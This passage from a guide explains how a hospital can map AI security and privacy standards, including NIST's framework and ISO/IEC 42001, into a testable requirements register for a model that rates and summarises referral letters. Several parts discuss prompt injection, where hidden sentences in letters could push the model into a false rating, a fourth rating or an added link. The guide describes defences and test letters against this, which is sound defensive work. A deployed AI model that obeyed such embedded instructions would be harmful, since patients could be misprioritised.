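Chaining mappings is risky because "intersects" does not carry over from one mapping to the next. Suppose the hospital's password rule overlaps with a provision on accounts for suppliers' staff, and that provision overlaps with another on vetting suppliers. The password rule still does not cover vetting. "Equal" and "subset" do carry over if both mappings use the same basis of comparison.

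### Why a mapped provision may still be unmet

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and describes 72 outcomes for an organisation to achieve. The crosswalk NIST published between this framework and ISO/IEC 42001 lists at least one counterpart in the standard for every outcome. It also includes all 38 entries of control guidance in the standard's Annex B. A hospital that followed ISO/IEC 42001 might conclude from this that it had achieved the whole framework.

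One pair in the crosswalk shows the mistake. Under the outcome Measure 2.7, an organisation evaluates the security and resilience of its AI system and documents the result. One of the counterparts listed for this outcome is B.3.2, on AI roles and responsibilities. If the hospital puts its head of IT security in charge of the model, it has assigned the role, but this does not evaluate the system. Assigning the role is at most a prerequisite. The crosswalk lists six other counterparts for Measure 2.7, but not the guidance on verification and validation (B.6.2.4), where one would expect to find security tests.

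Scarfone and colleagues also suggest examining a mapping in the opposite direction. Here, this shows that clause 6.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, on planning changes to the management system, has no counterpart in the crosswalk, so a hospital that worked only from NIST's framework could overlook it.

Even when a hospital's provision is equal to one in the standard, the hospital may not meet it in practice, because staff don't follow the rule or the measure doesn't work. ISO/IEC 42001's definition of a control includes a note that controls may not always have the intended effect. The hospital should therefore count a provision as met only after a test.

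### The official mappings and their status

NIST made its undated crosswalk from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The clause numbers are usable, but the table contains errors. One row labels B.2.2 "Customers", but B.2.2 covers the AI policy and B.10.4 covers customers. Another gives B.3.2, on roles, the title of clause 9.3.2, on management reviews. Because the table is a plain crosswalk, the hospital can use it to find relevant text but not to decide whether the hospital has met a provision.

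NIST is also preparing overlays for its SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls, each of which selects and adapts controls for one kind of system. NIST's page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned use cases, including an assistant based on a large language model, predictive AI and AI agents. The hospital's product fits two of them, because writing a summary is generative and rating urgency is predictive. As of 20 October 2026, the page listed no complete draft of any overlay. The latest text was an annotated outline for predictive AI from January, which NIST (2026) intends to include in two reports, NISTIR 8605 and 8605A.

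The overlays' new name comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, under which US departments and agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". A hospital that searches NIST's website for "AI" could therefore miss newer documents, although earlier ones keep their old titles. The hospital should identify sources in its register by document number.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft, published in December 2025, has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and stopping attacks that use AI. The hospital mainly needs the first. Comments closed in January 2026, and in April NIST (2026) proposed changes to the contents for discussion. The project's page, under its new name *Cyber SI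 Profile*, still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments".

The fourth official mapping is finished but hardly covers AI. *Cybersecurity — Guidance on using ISO and IEC standards in a cybersecurity framework* (ISO/IEC TS 27103) came out in February 2026 and replaced a 2018 report. It divides security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and matches each category of work to existing standards. The main change is that it now follows the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27002. The tables for the five functions don't refer to any of the AI standards.

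Those tables vary widely in detail. For data security, the table lists three controls, on classifying information, labelling it and handling storage media. For protective technology, it cites all of clause 8 of ISO/IEC 27002, whose 34 controls include data leakage prevention (8.12), which matters more for an AI system than labelling does. For continuous monitoring, it cites control 6.8, on staff reporting security events, rather than 8.16, on monitoring. The hospital can use TS 27103 to organise its security requirements, but it should check the controls in ISO/IEC 27002 before relying on any row.

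### Checking an unofficial mapping

Companies and volunteers also publish mappings, and some contain errors. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a table that relates the Annex A controls to SP 800-53, has several incorrect control titles.

| Control | Title given by Open Security Architecture | Actual subject |
|---|---|---|
| A.2.3 | AI roles and responsibilities | Fit with the organisation's other policies |
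| A.5.2 | AI risk assessment | Process for impact assessments |
| A.5.3 | AI risk treatment | Documentation of impact assessments |
| A.9.4 | Restriction of AI system autonomy | Intended use of the AI system |
| A.10.4 | Third-party monitoring for AI | Customers |

Anyone can find some of these errors without buying the standard. Its contents page lists risk assessment and risk treatment as clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.3, outside Annex A, and a note in the free preview identifies the control on roles as A.3.2. The contents page doesn't list the individual controls, but NIST's crosswalk gives the titles of the matching guidance in Annex B, which uses the same numbering as Annex A. Comparing the crosswalk with Open Security Architecture's list shows that the list omits A.7.6, on preparing data, and so has 37 controls instead of 38.

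These errors could affect the hospital's decisions. If it believed that A.9.4 was about autonomy, it might leave the control out because staff confirm every rating. It would then have no control to stop another department from using the model on discharge letters, which nobody has tested it on.

### Using AI to make the mapping

A language model can compare thousands of pairs of requirements in minutes, and NIST is exploring a related use. In August it published a draft of its *Quick-Start Guide for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for CSF Analysis and Reporting* (2026). The guide contains prompts for reviewing policies and for describing an organisation's current and target security (Vance, 2026, *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis*). Users can practise on files from a fictitious company. NIST accepted comments on the prompts until 15 October.

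The hospital should measure how accurate such a tool is on the hospital's own documents. Suppose that 60 of the 3,534 pairs of controls are related, and that the tool finds 54 of them (90%) but wrongly links 2% of the remaining pairs. It would then propose 123 links, of which 69, more than half, would be wrong.

If the tool misses a link, the hospital may waste some time writing a requirement it already has. It is more serious if the tool wrongly reports that an existing requirement covers a new provision, because the hospital then leaves a gap that it believes it has closed. Reviewers should therefore read both texts for every pair that the tool labels equal or a superset, and can check a sample of the others.

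The tool also needs the full text of the standards. A model given only control numbers and titles could easily invent plausible subjects like those in the table above. But ISO and IEC prohibit copying their standards without permission, so the hospital should check its licence before it uploads a standard to an AI service.

### Analysing security and privacy separately

Before the hospital fills in its register, it needs to know what could go wrong. The technical report *Security and privacy in artificial intelligence use cases* (ISO/IEC TR 27563, 2023) covers an overall assessment of the system, followed by concerns, risks, controls, assurance and plans. It treats security and privacy separately because the two analyses can differ. The hospital's answers might look like this.

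| Step | Security | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns | Someone could read, alter or block letters and ratings | An outside company learns about patients' illnesses |
| Risks | A sentence in a letter manipulates the rating; the model stops working and letters wait unseen | The supplier keeps letters or trains on them; a rare illness identifies a patient whose name the software removed |
| Controls | Access rights, a fixed format for answers, a second queue for unrated letters | Removal of identifying details, a deletion deadline, a ban on training |
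| Assurance | Testers submit invented letters with hostile instructions | Reviewers try to identify patients from what the supplier receives |
| Plans | Who switches the model off during an attack | Who informs patients and the regulator after a leak |

A combined analysis could miss some of these problems. Patients lose some privacy if the supplier authorises an engineer to read letters while fixing a fault, even though no one has broken into anything. An attacker who changes a rating from urgent to routine may harm a patient without learning anything about them.

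Neither column covers the most serious risk, which is that the model may rate an urgent letter as routine. This can happen without an attacker or a data leak, so a hospital that used only TR 27563 could produce a thorough analysis without ever setting a limit on wrong ratings. The hospital also needs the AI system impact assessment from ISO/IEC 42001, which would cover that risk.

### The register

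The hospital now turns each provision into a requirement that its engineers can implement and its testers can check. NIST's framework gives "the system shall respect the privacy of its users" as an example of a system requirement. That is a reasonable aim, but the hospital needs something more specific, because no tester could decide whether a system had met it.

In the third column, "subset" means the existing requirement is only part of the new provision. The hospital's lawyers expect the rating function to count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, so the register includes the Act's duty to keep logs.

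| Source provision | Existing requirement | Relation and gap | New system requirement | Control or PET | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access: ISO/IEC 27001, control 8.3 | Only staff of the receiving department shall be able to open a referral | Equal; no gap | None | Existing access rights | A user from another department tries to open a letter and its summary | Head of IT security |
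| Outages: NIST's AI framework, Measure 2.6 | The referral software shall be running again within 24 hours | Subset; 24 hours is too long for an urgent letter | The software shall send any letter without a rating after one hour to the staff queue | Second queue | Engineers disconnect the model and submit 20 invented letters | Referrals manager |
| Instructions in letters: ISO/IEC 27090, prompt injection | The software shall check incoming files for harmful code | Intersects; the check misses instructions in ordinary language | The software shall accept only plain text of up to 150 words and one of three ratings from the model | Fixed format for answers | 50 invented letters tell the model to add a link or a fourth rating; neither may reach the screen | Head of IT security |
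| Missed urgent letters: ISO/IEC 42001, A.5.4 and A.6.2.4 | None | No relationship; all of it is new | The model shall rate as urgent at least 95% of urgent letters that the doctor did not mark; the software shall never lower a doctor's own rating | A specialist reads every letter within five working days | The model rates 400 past letters and may miss at most 12; testers also submit 50 letters marked urgent | Medical director |
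| Details sent out: ISO/IEC 27701, A.1.4.5, and ISO/IEC 42001, A.6.2.4 | The software shall remove every detail that could identify a patient before text leaves the hospital | Contrary; removing so much makes the model miss more urgent letters | The software shall remove names, addresses and record numbers, and replace dates of birth with ages | Pseudonymisation | Staff search 1,000 processed letters for these details and repeat the test on 400 letters | Chief executive |
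| Storage and training: ISO/IEC 27701, A.1.4.8, and the final draft of ISO/IEC 27091 | Suppliers shall delete patient data when the contract ends | Subset; the supplier could keep letters for years and train on them | The supplier's system shall delete each letter within 24 hours and shall not pass letters to any training program | Trusted execution environment; contract terms | An auditor searches the supplier's storage for an invented letter after two days and inspects the connections to its training systems | Head of procurement |
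| Records: EU AI Act, Article 26, and ISO/IEC 42001, A.6.2.8 | The software shall log who opens each referral and keep the log for 12 months | Intersects; the log exceeds the six-month minimum but omits what the model suggested | The software shall also log the model version, its rating and the staff member's decision | Event log without the text of letters | An investigator lists every letter that one version rated in a chosen week | Referrals manager |

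Existing access rights cover the summaries because the software stores each one in the patient's record, behind the same access check as the letter. This would change if a later version emailed summaries to specialists. So although the hospital has no new requirement to implement, it should repeat the access test after each update.

The limit for outages has to be stricter because the model changes how staff find letters. Until now, a clerk could see every letter as it arrived. In the new system, letters appear in order of urgency only after they have been rated, so a fault could keep staff from seeing an urgent one. Under Measure 2.6, an organisation demonstrates among other things that its system "can fail safely". NIST doesn't set a time limit for this, so the hospital's specialists had to choose the hour.

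Letters that contain instructions are harder to deal with here than in an office assistant, because a referral letter is supposed to influence the rating. "Please see this patient urgently" is a normal sentence in a referral, and a filter that blocked such wording would also block letters from the doctors who most need a quick answer. The hospital therefore limits what the model can send back. A patient who hides a sentence in an attached document might still get an undeserved urgent rating and delay someone else, but a specialist who reads the letter can correct the rating.

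The hospital should also record the edition or draft of each source in the register. It should recheck the ISO/IEC 27091 row once ISO and IEC publish the final text.

### Setting the limit for missed urgent letters

The hospital itself chose the 5% limit on missed letters. About 200 of the 2,000 letters each week are urgent, and the referring doctors mark 160 of those as urgent. The software never lowers a doctor's rating, so the model can only miss the other 40. At the 5% limit, it would miss about two letters a week. Specialists still read every letter within five working days, but they may read one marked "routine" less carefully.

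The hospital tests the model on 400 past letters, about ten weeks' worth, that two specialists rated urgent but the referring doctor had not marked as urgent. If it tested the model on all urgent letters, the model could do well by repeating what the doctors had already marked. If the model misses no more than 12 of the 400, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 5%.

The model also writes summaries, so the full register would need a similar limit on how often they leave out an important symptom or medicine.

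### When two sources conflict

The software removes identifying details under a rule the hospital originally wrote for research data. It takes out names, dates, places, occupations and rare conditions. It also mistakes some disease names for surnames, so it cuts "Parkinson's" from "Parkinson's disease".

The testers run the same 400 urgent letters through the model three times. With the full text, the model misses 10. When they remove everything the rule covers, it misses the same 10 and 10 others, well over the limit of 12. When they remove only names, addresses and record numbers, and replace dates of birth with ages, it misses 11.

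Removing less makes patients easier to identify. Reviewers take 200 letters from which the software has removed only these details and try to identify the patients using public information. They identify three, for example because a letter mentions a rare illness and an unusual job. They identify nobody from the 200 letters processed under the stricter rule. A rate of three in 200 suggests that the supplier could identify about 30 patients a week if it tried, although the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from six to nearly 90. In return, the model would catch about one more urgent letter each week.

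Neither a mapping nor the GDPR can determine how many patients may be left identifiable for the sake of one urgent letter. The GDPR's data minimisation principle limits data to what is necessary but also requires it to be adequate for the purpose, so both sides can cite it. The data protection officer's role under the GDPR is to advise, so management has to decide. The chief executive owns this row because the medical director and the head of IT security would each be judging their own requirement.

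We think the hospital should remove less from the letters, provided the supplier processes them in a trusted execution environment and deletes them within a day. The main danger is that someone at the supplier identifies a patient, and those two measures make that much less likely. Under the stricter rule, the model misses urgent letters that only the specialists would catch, and they may not read them for up to five working days.

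The chief executive should record the figures, the option the hospital rejected and what would reopen the decision, such as the supplier offering a version that runs on the hospital's own servers. With that version, it would be much harder to argue that the hospital needs to send letters to another company, and the model could read the full text.
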